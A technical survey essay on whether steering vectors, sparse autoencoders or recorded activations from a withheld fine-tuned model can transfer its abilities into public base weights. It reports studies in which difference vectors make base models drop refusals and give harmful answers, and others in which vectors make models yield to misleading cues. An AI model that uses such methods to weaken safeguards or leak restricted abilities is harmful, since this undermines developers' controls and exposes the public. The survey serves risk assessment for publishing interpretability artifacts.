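# Can steering vectors, dictionary features or activations carry a restricted model's abilities into public weights?

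## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that its developer sets by training. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text or on scored tasks. Fine-tuning can change how a model talks, make it better at mathematics or teach it facts. A company that has fine-tuned a public model may keep the result private because the new abilities look dangerous or are worth money.

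The same company may still want to publish research on its private model. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model while it runs, produces objects that researchers like to share, such as vectors that push a model towards some behaviour, or dictionaries that split its internal states into recognisable concepts. These objects are not copies of the weights, but they are derived from the private model and can be applied to the public model it was developed from.

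A developer starts with a public model, called the *base model* even if its makers had already trained it to chat. The developer fine-tunes it and withholds the new weights, which makes the result a *restricted model*. The developer then publishes an artifact computed from the restricted model. An outsider has only this artifact and the base model, with no access to the restricted model, even through a chat window, or to its training data. The question is how much of what the fine-tuning added the outsider can recover. The outsider could always fine-tune the base model independently, so the artifact matters for what it adds beyond that.

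### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. In the standard description, from the online interpretability series Transformer Circuits Thread, each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP layer, which works on one token at a time. Both layers take their input from a running vector, the *residual stream*, and add their output to it. An *activation* is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, where each activation in the residual stream has 1,152 numbers.

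Since the layers communicate by addition, an experimenter can add something too:

h′ = h + αv

Steering replaces h, the activation the model has just computed at the chosen layer, with h′ = h + αv. Here v is a *steering vector*, a list of numbers the same length as h. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. The next layer receives h′, and no weights change. In the plain form of the method, v is the same for every prompt and token, so any adjustment to the text being processed has to come from the later layers.

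### How each artifact is made

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways to get v into differences between prompts, optimisation, and dictionaries. The simplest method runs one model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one activation from the other. A more robust version averages over many pairs of examples with and without the behaviour. In optimisation, the researcher freezes the model and trains v itself. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this with a target that resembles a restricted model. They learn one vector for each chosen layer of a base model, so that its outputs imitate those of a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards correct answers. Each vector is learned in the base model itself, but the fine-tuned model's outputs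 shape it.

A *difference vector* compares the two models directly. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, build theirs in four steps:

1. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on identical prompts and store the activations of both at the same layer.
2. Subtract, token by token: fine-tuned minus base.
3. Average over the tokens of each prompt, so that a long prompt counts no more than a short one.
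4. Average over all prompts. The result is v.

Their fine-tuned model had learned to write insecure code, and their prompts were 6,000 requests for code with the answers removed. They then added v to the base model's residual stream with α = 3. The choice of prompts is part of the method. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies the same subtraction to the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, and the average differences still indicate what the model was trained on.

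A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, give a common version. For an activation x, the encoder computes

z = Top-k(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),

where Top-k keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as

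x̃ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training makes x̃ as close to x as it can. Each column of W_dec is a *feature*, one direction in the dictionary, and many features match a concept that a person can name. A feature can serve as a steering vector, so a published dictionary is a large collection of steering vectors. Whether it contains anything learned from the restricted model depends on which model produced the activations it was trained on. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) trained an SAE on the base model of GPT-4o, using pre-training documents, and then applied it to fine-tuned versions. A dictionary trained this way can describe the fine-tuned models but contains nothing learned from them.

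A *crosscoder* is a dictionary trained on two models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced the method. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant in which the two models share one encoding of each input, but every feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the base model's activation and one for the chat model's. A feature counts as "chat-only" if its base direction has shrunk to almost nothing. This label is an unreliable guide for an outsider looking for what the fine-tuning added. Minder and colleagues found that the original training penalty can shrink the base direction to zero even when the concept is present in the base model, or can hide that the base model expresses it through other features. A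 different sparsity rule, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts, removed most of these false positives.

*Recorded activations* are a file of inputs and the activations a model computed on them. Steering vectors and dictionary features are both derived from such records, and researchers need them in bulk. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs for each crosscoder. If a developer publishes such a file for a restricted model, including the inputs, the outsider can run the base model on the same inputs and subtract one set of activations from the other to get a difference vector without further help.

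An *adapter*, included here for contrast, is a small set of added weights, usually a LoRA, that stores the result of fine-tuning. Anyone can attach it to the base model, so publishing the adapter amounts to publishing the restricted model.

### Behaviour, skill and knowledge

Whether an artifact "works" depends heavily on what the fine-tuning had added, and it helps to keep three kinds of addition apart.

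A **behaviour** is a tendency in how the model responds, such as its tone, its readiness to refuse or a bias towards some topic. For example, the insecure-code model of Cao and colleagues gave harmful answers to requests unrelated to code after its training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* includes another example, a model that expressed a love of cats after finetuning.

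A **skill** is better use of what the model can already do. On one reading, much of the recent work on mathematical reasoning concerns skills. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that RL mostly teaches a model when to use operations the base model can already carry out, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in which trained steering vectors alone recovered the mathematics performance of RL-tuned models. *Elicitation* means bringing out an ability that a model already has.

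**Knowledge** means facts or procedures that the base model lacks. Researchers can plant facts by fine-tuning a model on invented documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examines models that had learned false claims this way, including some about baking cakes. Difference vectors from the cake model revealed the topic of its training, technical cooking, but getting a base model to state the planted claims correctly would be much more demanding.

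The border between skill and knowledge is blurry, and a benchmark score can't settle which of the two a model has gained. Venhoff and colleagues compare RL-trained models with models that learned by imitating a stronger model's written solutions. Both types reach similar scores in mathematics, but by their account the imitators had learned new ways of reasoning. Under the definition used here, part of that gain is knowledge, because the base model did not have those procedures. The classification depends on what the base model lacked, which is often hard to establish.

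### Portable artifacts and live donors

In any transfer, the artifact or activation comes from the *donor* model and is used in the *recipient* model. A *portable artifact* works on new inputs without the donor running. Steering vectors and difference vectors are portable because the outsider can download v once and then add it to the base model's activations on any prompt.

Other experiments need a *live donor*, one that runs alongside the recipient. The main method is *activation patching*, which replaces a model's activation with one computed elsewhere, here by another model on the same input. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, run two checkpoints side by side, overwrite the recipient's residual stream at one layer with the donor's, and keep doing so at every token while the recipient writes its answer. As they note, this is equivalent to joining the donor's layers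 up to that point to the recipient's layers after it. Anyone who patches from a restricted model in this way is therefore running a good part of the restricted model. (Sharma and Trivedi mostly send activations from the base model into the fine-tuned one, the reverse of what the outsider wants, though they also test the other direction.)

The need for a donor can be easy to miss. Venhoff and colleagues build a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while a handful of steering vectors adjust its activations. An outsider could reuse those vectors but could not apply them as the method does without also running the donor, which here is the fine-tuned model. At each token, the method checks whether the two models disagree about what comes next, then uses the fine-tuned model's activations to choose a vector. Results with a live donor still matter to the question because they show what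 the activations carry when access is unrestricted, but they do not show what an outsider can do.

Recorded activations help only on the recorded inputs when they are patched directly into the base model, but training the base model to match them might produce a modified model that works on any input.

### Gap recovered

The measure that makes these experiments comparable is the *gap recovered*:

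gap recovered = (score with artifact − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

Suppose the base model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly, the fine-tuned model 80%, and the base model with the artifact 70%. The artifact has added 30 points out of a possible 40, so the gap recovered is 75%. Some papers instead divide the new score by the fine-tuned score, which gives 70/80, or 87.5%. This second measure overstates the artifact's effect, because the base model without the artifact would already get 40/80, or 50%.

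Papers report either the share of the gap or the share of the score, and sometimes the word "recovers" is used for both. Venhoff and colleagues report the share of the gap. Wang and colleagues insert an SAE into a model during training to pass on the results of RL. They report the share of the score, with one of their models recovering 98.2% of the RL-trained model's performance. The table gives both measures, calculated from the published scores.

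| Case | Base | With artifact | Fine-tuned | Gap recovered | Share of fine-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 | 70 | 80 | 75% | 87.5% |
| Venhoff and colleagues, 7B RL pair, MATH500 | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 49.7% | 86% |
| Wang and colleagues, SAE-guided training, six benchmarks | 41.18 | 47.28 | 48.16 | 87% | 98.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, same data, no SAE | 41.18 | 39.00 | 48.16 | −31% | 81% |

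In the bottom row, ordinary fine-tuning on the same question-and-answer data made the model worse, but the model still scored 81% as high as the RL-trained model.

Gap recovered has two weaknesses. When the fine-tuned model is only slightly better than the base model, a small change in the score changes the ratio a lot. For the smallest RL pair in Venhoff and colleagues' experiments, recovery on one mathematics test was 107.4%, although the score was only 0.7 of a point above the fine-tuned model's. The ratio also doesn't show where a gain came from. Wang and colleagues repeated their procedure with an SAE trained on the base model's activations, so that nothing in it came from the RL-trained model, and the average score of 48.06 still recovered nearly the whole gap. That gain was elicitation, so a developer could not have prevented it by withholding an artifact.

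### Why the shared starting point matters

All of this relies on the two models being related by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture, the tokenizer, the number of layers and the length of each activation unchanged, so one model's activation can be subtracted from the other's. For the result to be useful, corresponding numbers in the two activations must also represent nearly the same thing.

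A model's activations mostly keep their directions after fine-tuning. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared activations before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity never fell below 0.96. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) applied the same 171 emotion vectors to base and tuned models of three sizes, and the readings correlated at between .9967 and .9993. Dictionaries also carry over. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a LessWrong post, reports that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the base version of Mistral-7B or Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked about as well on the chat version as the chat model's own SAE, though Gemma v1 2B was an exception.

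These figures slightly overstate the similarity. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of about 16 degrees, so two vectors of equal length would differ by more than a quarter of that length. When Chopra passed the same activations through an SAE made for the original model, similarity between the feature readings dropped as low as 0.557 in a late layer. In the emotion study, after the researchers subtracted the mean from the readings, substantial agreement remained at the smallest and largest of the three sizes but not at the middle one.

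A steering vector also works only if the recipient's later layers, whose weights it leaves unchanged, can already act on the signal it adds. Similarity scores don't reveal this limit. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier step. A steering vector computed from the base model's activations triggered backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as one from the reasoning model, so the direction existed in both. Neither vector triggered backtracking in the base model.

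## How much each artifact could carry in principle

An artifact cannot carry more information than its file can hold, so file size is the easiest limit to work out. Llama-3.1-8B, a public Meta model used in several of the studies below, has 8 billion parameters (its weights), 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, one steering vector for it takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KB, roughly three pages of plain text. An SAE with 65,536 features needs an encoder and a decoder of 4,096 × 65,536 numbers each. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that a LoRA adapter of rank 8, a common small setting, has 0.26% as many parameters as this model, or about 21 million.

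| Artifact | Numbers stored | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 8 KB |
| One vector per layer | 131,072 | 256 KB |
| Rank-8 adapter | about 21 million | about 42 MB |
| SAE with 65,536 features | about 537 million | about 1 GB |
| Activations at one layer for a million tokens | about 4.1 billion | about 8 GB |
| The model's own weights | about 8 billion | about 16 GB |

The adapter is a useful baseline for size because it stores everything that one kind of fine-tuning added. A full set of steering vectors is about 160 times smaller than the adapter, while the SAE is about 25 times larger and the recorded activations are nearly 200 times larger. Size therefore meaningfully limits only what the vectors could carry, and it can't rule out that the SAE or the activations contain everything the fine-tuning added. Much of what those two contain describes things the base model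 also does, because fine-tuning barely changes the direction of most activations.

### How much text one vector can hold

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of a vector's nominal capacity a language model can use. For each text, they trained a separate vector, placed before the text, until the frozen model correctly predicted more than 99% of the tokens, each from the vector and the correct preceding text. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens, or over a thousand words.

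The vector did not supply all of that, because a language model can predict many of the tokens in ordinary prose without it. For strings of random words, the limit fell to 792 tokens. A fairer measure is how many bits of uncertainty the vector removes, which was about 4,900 for the book passages and 4,500 for the random words. The vector nominally holds 65,536 bits, so the model could use about 7% of them. Capacity also depends on which model reads the vector. The limit was 128 tokens for Pythia-2.8B, an older model, and 512 for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

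Reciting a text is very different from having a general skill. A vector can act as the cue for a passage, which is the same every time, but long division requires the recipient to process each problem correctly and produce a different output, even for problems nobody has written down. The experiment also required having the text in advance and searching for a vector that would trigger it. A difference vector is an average over many prompts, and nobody has optimised it to hold any particular passage. The 1,568-token result is therefore better evidence of how much a developer could leak deliberately than of how much an honest one would leak by accident.

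### Bits of knowledge per parameter

Weights hold facts less densely than their file size suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on short biographies of large populations of invented people, each with a name, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. They then calculated the fewest bits a model must be storing to know the facts as accurately as it did. This minimum was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and shapes when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When the training data contained seven parts useless text to one part useful text, the capacity for useful facts at 100 presentations fell by a factor of 20.

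*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models. Its measure is broader because it includes all the information a model retains about its particular training set, excluding what it has learned about the general process that produces such data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

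At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter in the table could store about 42 million bits. One of the invented biographies takes roughly 75 bits, including the name, so the adapter could hold more than half a million of them. The single vector in Kuratov and colleagues' experiment, at about 4,900 bits, could hold about 65. These figures are rough because the 2-bit estimate comes from whole models trained from scratch, and an adapter fitted to an existing model may store more or less per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could also answer a question about any one person, whereas the vector would cue a recitation of all 65 biographies.

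### What adding a constant can and cannot compute

Many layers in a network compute Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b, the bias, is a fixed list of numbers. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes a steered layer as Wh + b + mv, with m for the strength, which is the original layer with b + mv in place of b. Steering is therefore equivalent to editing a bias. (It is not equivalent to editing W. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) makes this point, and also separates addition from amplification, which multiplies however much of a direction the activation already contains. Amplifying an absent direction does nothing, while adding can introduce it.)

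Dang and Ngo (2026), in *One Offset, Many Models*, give an exact statement of what a constant leaves out. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by ΔW, then for an input x it adds ΔWx to the output. Writing x̄ for the average input,

ΔWx = ΔWx̄ + ΔW(x − x̄).

The term ΔWx̄ is the same for every prompt, while the other term varies. The constant terms therefore carry no information about the prompt. If a model that keeps only these terms answers two questions differently, the difference comes from the base model's own weights.

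A constant can still change the model's behavior a lot. Suppose one unit in the recipient outputs max(0, x − 10), where x measures some property of the prompt and never exceeds 8, so the unit always outputs zero. Adding a constant 10 to its input makes it output x, and the model starts responding to a property it already measured but didn't use. A constant can't have this effect if nothing in the model measures x.

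Dang and Ngo tried this on 31 public models from 26 groups, all fine-tuned to answer questions by picking one of a few labels. They replaced each model's weight changes with constants and averaged accuracy over 36 benchmarks. Of the 22 models that had gained between 8 and 25 points from fine-tuning, 20 kept between 4.5 and 10.7 points. The upper limit hardly changed as the fine-tuning got stronger, so six models that had gained 20 to 24 points kept only 29–47% of their gain. For two other strong models, the constants made the base model worse. A fixed correction to the label scores at the output gained at most 1.2 points, which suggests that the constants inside the network changed what the base model computed rather than only adjusting its final answers.

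The constants were also interchangeable between groups. An average of several groups' constants improved an untouched base model by 8.8 to 10.5 points, about as much as adapters that Dang and Ngo trained on public data. So in this case, an outsider without the artifact could have obtained most of the part of the fine-tuning that fits in a constant. But picking labels is a narrow task, and the 10-point ceiling may not hold for other tasks.

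### Steering compared with changing the weights

Adila and colleagues use "steering" in a broader sense, where the change to an activation may itself depend on that activation. Their analysis starts with the MLP layer in its usual modern form:

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h.

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A small change Δh to the activation affects the output through W_gΔh and W_uΔh. A small change to the weights affects it through (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h, which appear in the same places in the formula, and through an extra term, (ΔW_d)m, which steering applied after the layer can supply. To a first approximation, then, steering can imitate fine-tuning, but a constant vector can't do so in general, because (ΔW_g)h varies with h and Δh would have to vary with it.

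The match becomes perfect if Δh is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's, recomputed for every token. A live donor would provide this difference. Adila and colleagues use this "oracle" as a theoretical target and call it impractical.

Even when steering depends on the input, it can express different functions from fine-tuning. A block adds F(x) to the residual stream x, so its output is x + F(x). Fine-tuning the block changes only F(x), while steering after the block acts on the sum and can't easily separate the two terms. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with F(x) = max(0, x).

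| Change | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 |
| Add a constant c | 4 + c | −2 + c |
| Steer by multiplying the sum by β | 4β | −2β |
| Fine-tune so that F(x) becomes αF(x) | 2 + 2α | −2 |

With α = −1, the fine-tuned block outputs 0 and −2, and no choice of c or β gives that pair. Setting β = ½ gives 2 and −1, which the fine-tuned block cannot produce because its second output stays at −2. In a real network, activations have thousands of dimensions and later layers can compensate, so the separation is much less strict than in this example.

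In practice, the input-dependent version came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. It used small trained networks at every layer, with at most 0.04% as many parameters as the model. A developer should think of these networks as closer to adapters than to steering vectors. Adila and colleagues also trained one constant vector per layer, the 256 KB case. On Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors scored 86.6 against 86.4 for full fine-tuning on Winogrande, a test of common sense, but 39.7 against 44.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Qwen 3 4B, they scored 65.3 against 77.1 on ListOps, which consists of nested operations on lists of digits. The vectors were trained on each task, so they show what constants can express when optimised for it. An average taken from a restricted model's activations might carry less. Adila and colleagues also say that the theory is local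 and may break down when the changes are large.

### What a learned prefix cannot teach

Prefix-tuning trains a few vectors and places them before the prompt at every layer, with the weights frozen. It resembles steering in that any new ability has to come from the existing weights, and theorists have studied its limits more closely. The main argument comes from Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*

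An attention layer builds its output for each token as a weighted average over the tokens it attends to, with weights that sum to 1. A prefix takes some share a of that total. The weights on the real tokens all shrink by the same factor, 1 − a, and the output becomes

t′ = a·p + (1 − a)·t,

where t is the original output and p is a fixed vector determined by the prefix. If a token gave 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, and the prefix takes half, the figures become 30% and 15%. The ratio is still two to one. The prefix can only pull the layer's output towards p, while fine-tuning can change which words the layer looks at.

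Petrov and colleagues tested this on very small models. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix-tuning scored 0%. Another model had learned four tasks without any signal for which one to perform, and a prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix could also combine two known tasks, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but it scored only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurs. The prefix's parameter count doesn't explain this failure, because in a similar model a LoRA with exactly as many parameters as a 12-vector prefix learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while the prefix scored 0%.

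The proof covers a single attention layer. In a deeper model, the effect of the prefix or of steering at one layer can alter attention at the next. Attention scores come from a product x_iᵀHx_j between the activations of two tokens, where H is part of the weights. Adding v to every activation turns this into x_iᵀHx_j + vᵀHx_j, plus terms that are equal for every j and cancel out. The new term can draw attention towards a certain kind of token, but it does so equally for every token i. Counting needs a rule such as "find the other tokens equal to this one", which depends on H, and steering does not change H.

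*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes part of this account. In its experiments, prefixes performed badly even though they changed attention patterns considerably, with longer prefixes changing them more. The paper concludes that fixed attention does not explain the bad performance. Its formula for the output agrees with the one above, and some of the change it measured may just be attention moving to the prefix. Toy experiments with digits are unlikely to settle the disagreement about why prefixes underperform on large models.

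Other proofs also show limits on learned prompts. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a pair of training examples that no learned prompt of any length can make a one-layer model memorise, although tuning the MLP weights can. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for transformers of any depth, the number of question-and-answer pairs a learned prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length. Other theorems seem to show the opposite, that a learned prompt can produce almost any function, but they rely on transformers with weights designed for the purpose. Petrov and colleagues build one in which a single vector works as a lookup table from every possible input token to a chosen output, and remark that trained models do not behave like this.

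Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find a related limit by treating a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. They trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases. A prefix of six learned vectors was enough to make a network predict a coin with bias 0.2 as well as possible. Fine-tuning the weights could adapt the network fully to a 50:50 mixture of two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, but no prefix could, because evidence strong enough to settle the network on one coin rules out the other. Learned vectors also made untrained networks into fairly good predictors, so random weights evidently contain enough for a prefix to work with on very simple tasks. This result fits less well with the idea that prefixes only elicit existing abilities.

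### Testing whether the recipient has the concept

If so much depends on what the recipient already contains, it would help to measure that in advance. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to do it. A model's last step is to multiply its final activation by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Billa applies this step early, to the activations at each intermediate layer, and counts how often the correct answer already has the top score. He also trains a small network at each layer to find the answer when it is there in some less direct form. The two measures give three cases:

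- The model's own last step can read the answer. Steering with a difference between averages should work.
- Only the trained network can find it. Simple steering should fail, though a more elaborate method might succeed.
- Neither can find it. By Billa's account the layer does not represent the concept, and no steering method can work there.

For 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, the direct measure at its best layer predicted how far steering could shift the answer, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering by continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. Concepts related to odd and even numbers had direct scores below 0.05, and steering with them typically shifted the answer by less than 0.01.

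The claim about the third case goes beyond what these experiments show. Billa tested only steering by differences between averages, on one-token answers, and part of the correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. The claim is still plausible, because backtracking vectors fail in base models even though the direction is present there.

A vector can always force a particular word by raising that word's score near the last layer. In one demonstration, Billa steered a model to complete "The capital of England is" with "Paris". A planted fact would produce much the same output on that one prompt. But adding the vector to every prompt pushes every answer toward "Paris", whether or not that is correct.

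### What the theory permits

In theory, there is hardly any obstacle to transferring behaviour. A change of tone or a lower readiness to refuse applies to most prompts alike, so a constant vector suits it. A base model trained on a large part of the internet can also already write in most of the ways a developer might want to suppress. A behaviour that appears only under some condition is harder to transfer, because the recipient model must recognise the condition on its own.

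A skill can transfer to the extent that the base model already has the necessary components but doesn't use them. Mathematics may be such a case, since trained vectors can recover gains from reinforcement learning. A procedure that needs new attention patterns should mostly not transfer, though none of the proofs settles this for deep models of realistic size.

The limit is tightest for knowledge. At the rate Kuratov and colleagues measured, 32 vectors would hold about 156,000 bits, or 20 KB. That is enough for a short dangerous protocol if someone trained the vectors to store it, but far too little for a large body of facts. Answering separate questions about those facts would also require changes that depend on the question, which constant vectors can't provide. Dictionaries and recorded activations don't have this size limit, and training the base model on recordings also avoids the limits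 of constant vectors.

An artifact's size sets an upper limit on how much information it can carry, but predicts very little about its effect or what usable information it contains. An 8 KB vector can change the tone of everything a model writes, because the model can already write. Eight gigabytes of activations recorded while a model processes cooking pages may contain nothing usable about a chemistry procedure that the same model learned.

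## Fixed vectors and behaviour

Adding a fixed vector can sometimes give a base model a whole behaviour that came from fine-tuning. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measured this for misleading cues. A cue is text that points to one option of a multiple-choice question without giving evidence for it, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B." Chat models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue.

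### Giving in to a misleading cue

The base model was Llama-3.1-8B with no chat training. The donor was an early stage of Tulu-3, taken after training on 939,000 examples. Tulu-3 is a chat model that the research institute AllenAI developed from the same base. Gupta and colleagues computed a difference vector from activations on multiple-choice prompts without cues, at the last token, where the answer begins. They added the vector to the base model at the same position and tested the result on 120 held-out prompts with cues.

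The base model chose the cued wrong option on 18% of these prompts, and the fine-tuned model chose it on 78%. With the vector, the base model chose it on 87%, a larger increase than fine-tuning produced.

| Model tested | Chose the cued option | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18% | 0% |
| Base + random direction of similar length | 18% | 0% |
| Base + difference vector from general prompts | 28% | 17% |
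| Base + vector made from the base model alone | 62% | 73% |
| Base + difference vector from multiple-choice prompts | 87% | 115% |
| Fine-tuned model | 78% | 100% |

The rates are high partly because the test used questions on which another chat model had already given in. Also, 45 of the 120 test prompts shared a question with a prompt used to make the vector, but with a different kind of cue. Neither point explains the difference in rates between the vector and the random direction.

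The vector transferred much less of the donor's accuracy. Without a cue, the steered model answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model. The base model scored about 3% on similar questions in chat format, so the vector closed roughly half of the accuracy gap between the base and fine-tuned models.

That 3% also suggests that the vector got the base model to treat a chat prompt as a question to answer. Llama-3.1-8B rarely answers questions in chat format correctly, because it has had no chat training. When Gupta and colleagues presented questions as plain text, it followed the cue on 75% of those it could otherwise answer, compared with 58% for Meta's own chat version. The base model was therefore susceptible to cues before fine-tuning, and the vector seems to have made this susceptibility appear in chat prompts too.

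A vector's effect depends heavily on the prompts used to compute it. A vector computed from general prompts, rather than multiple-choice ones, pointed in much the same direction as the successful vector (cosine similarity about 0.7) but recovered only 17% of the gap. A developer therefore can't judge what a vector will do from its similarity to one that works.

### Instruction-following vectors from chat models

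Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, took vectors from chat models in a different way. They ran one model on the same requests with and without an added instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for JSON, a structured data format. The average difference in activations over many requests gave one vector per instruction. They varied the strength by token, adding just enough of the vector to raise the activation to the level typical of prompts containing the instruction. An outsider could do this too, since it takes only the vector and one published average.

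Google's Gemma 2 has chat and base versions at 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Adding steering vectors from each chat model to the base model of the same size made the base model follow format instructions more often, whether or not the prompt also stated the instruction. A brevity vector from the larger chat model shortened the larger base model's answers, and increasing the vector's strength shortened them further.

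An outsider can make vectors in the same way from the base model itself, without a donor, so a donor's vectors help only if they work better than those. In the 2B model, vectors from the donor, a chat model, worked better than the base model's own in both settings. Stolfo and colleagues report no such advantage for the 9B model.

The effect is modest compared with ordinary prompting. When Stolfo and colleagues left the instruction out of the prompt and steered four chat models with their own vectors, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 10% to about 30%. Writing the instruction in the prompt, without steering, gave between 60% and 90%.

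Some instructions also suit a fixed vector better than others. Steering helped a lot with writing everything in lower case, which means the same thing for every request. It helped much less with ending on a particular sentence, because that sentence differed from prompt to prompt. For the same reason, a mean-difference vector can fail where token-by-token activations from a live donor succeed.

### Misaligned answers: an added ability or a lost restraint

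Cao and colleagues' insecure-code models are closer to something a developer might want to withhold. The main base model, Qwen3.5-27B, had already learned to refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning, it answered some of them, and steering the base model with the difference vector had the same effect. The steered model gave misaligned answers in all 16 categories of harmful request covered by two public test sets.

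On the first set, the base model gave harmful and coherent answers to 0% of requests, the fine-tuned model to 19.8% and the steered model to 23.3%. On the second, the rates were 0%, 28.7% and 35.3%. Steering therefore recovered 118% of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models on the first set and 123% on the second. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice also raised the rate of harmful answers. A vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result depends on what the donor model learned.

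The steered model differed from the donor, however. The donor's harmful answers often contained stray code, scoring 40 out of 100 for this on the first test set, while the steered model's scored 11. In two of the smaller models, fine-tuning lowered the share of requests answered, but the vector from the fine-tuned model raised it. Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.2% of the requests in the first set before fine-tuning, 0.6% after it, and 20.5% when the vector was added to the base model. Gemma3-12B went from 2.9% to 1.9% with fine-tuning and to 11.2% with the vector. In these cases the vector can't simply have passed on the donor's behaviour, because the donor rarely answered the requests itself.

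The vector more likely weakens a restraint. The fine-tuning data consisted of programming tasks, so the content of an answer about fraud or illegal goods must have come from what the base model already knew. Korznikov and colleagues (2025), cited by Cao and colleagues, weakened refusals with random vectors, which contain no knowledge of any subject. The secure-code result shows that not every vector does this at a given setting, but it doesn't show that the vectors that succeed contain any knowledge of the topics.

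The choice of tests supports the same conclusion. Earlier research distinguishes emergent misalignment from an ordinary loss of refusals, because a misaligned model may still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open questions. Cao and colleagues tested direct harmful requests, which mostly measure whether the model refuses, and used another language model to grade the answers for harm and coherence. This shows that the steered model complied, but it gives little evidence about whether the answers would let a person do anything they couldn't do before.

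The risk of publishing such a vector depends on why the developer restricted the model. If the model is private because it lacks safeguards, the vector can help an outsider get much of the same behaviour from a public model. The additional harm may be small, since people can already weaken public models' refusals in other ways. If the model is private because it has learned something dangerous, these experiments are weak evidence for or against a vector transferring that ability, because the fine-tuning taught nothing of that kind.

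### Getting the behaviour without a donor

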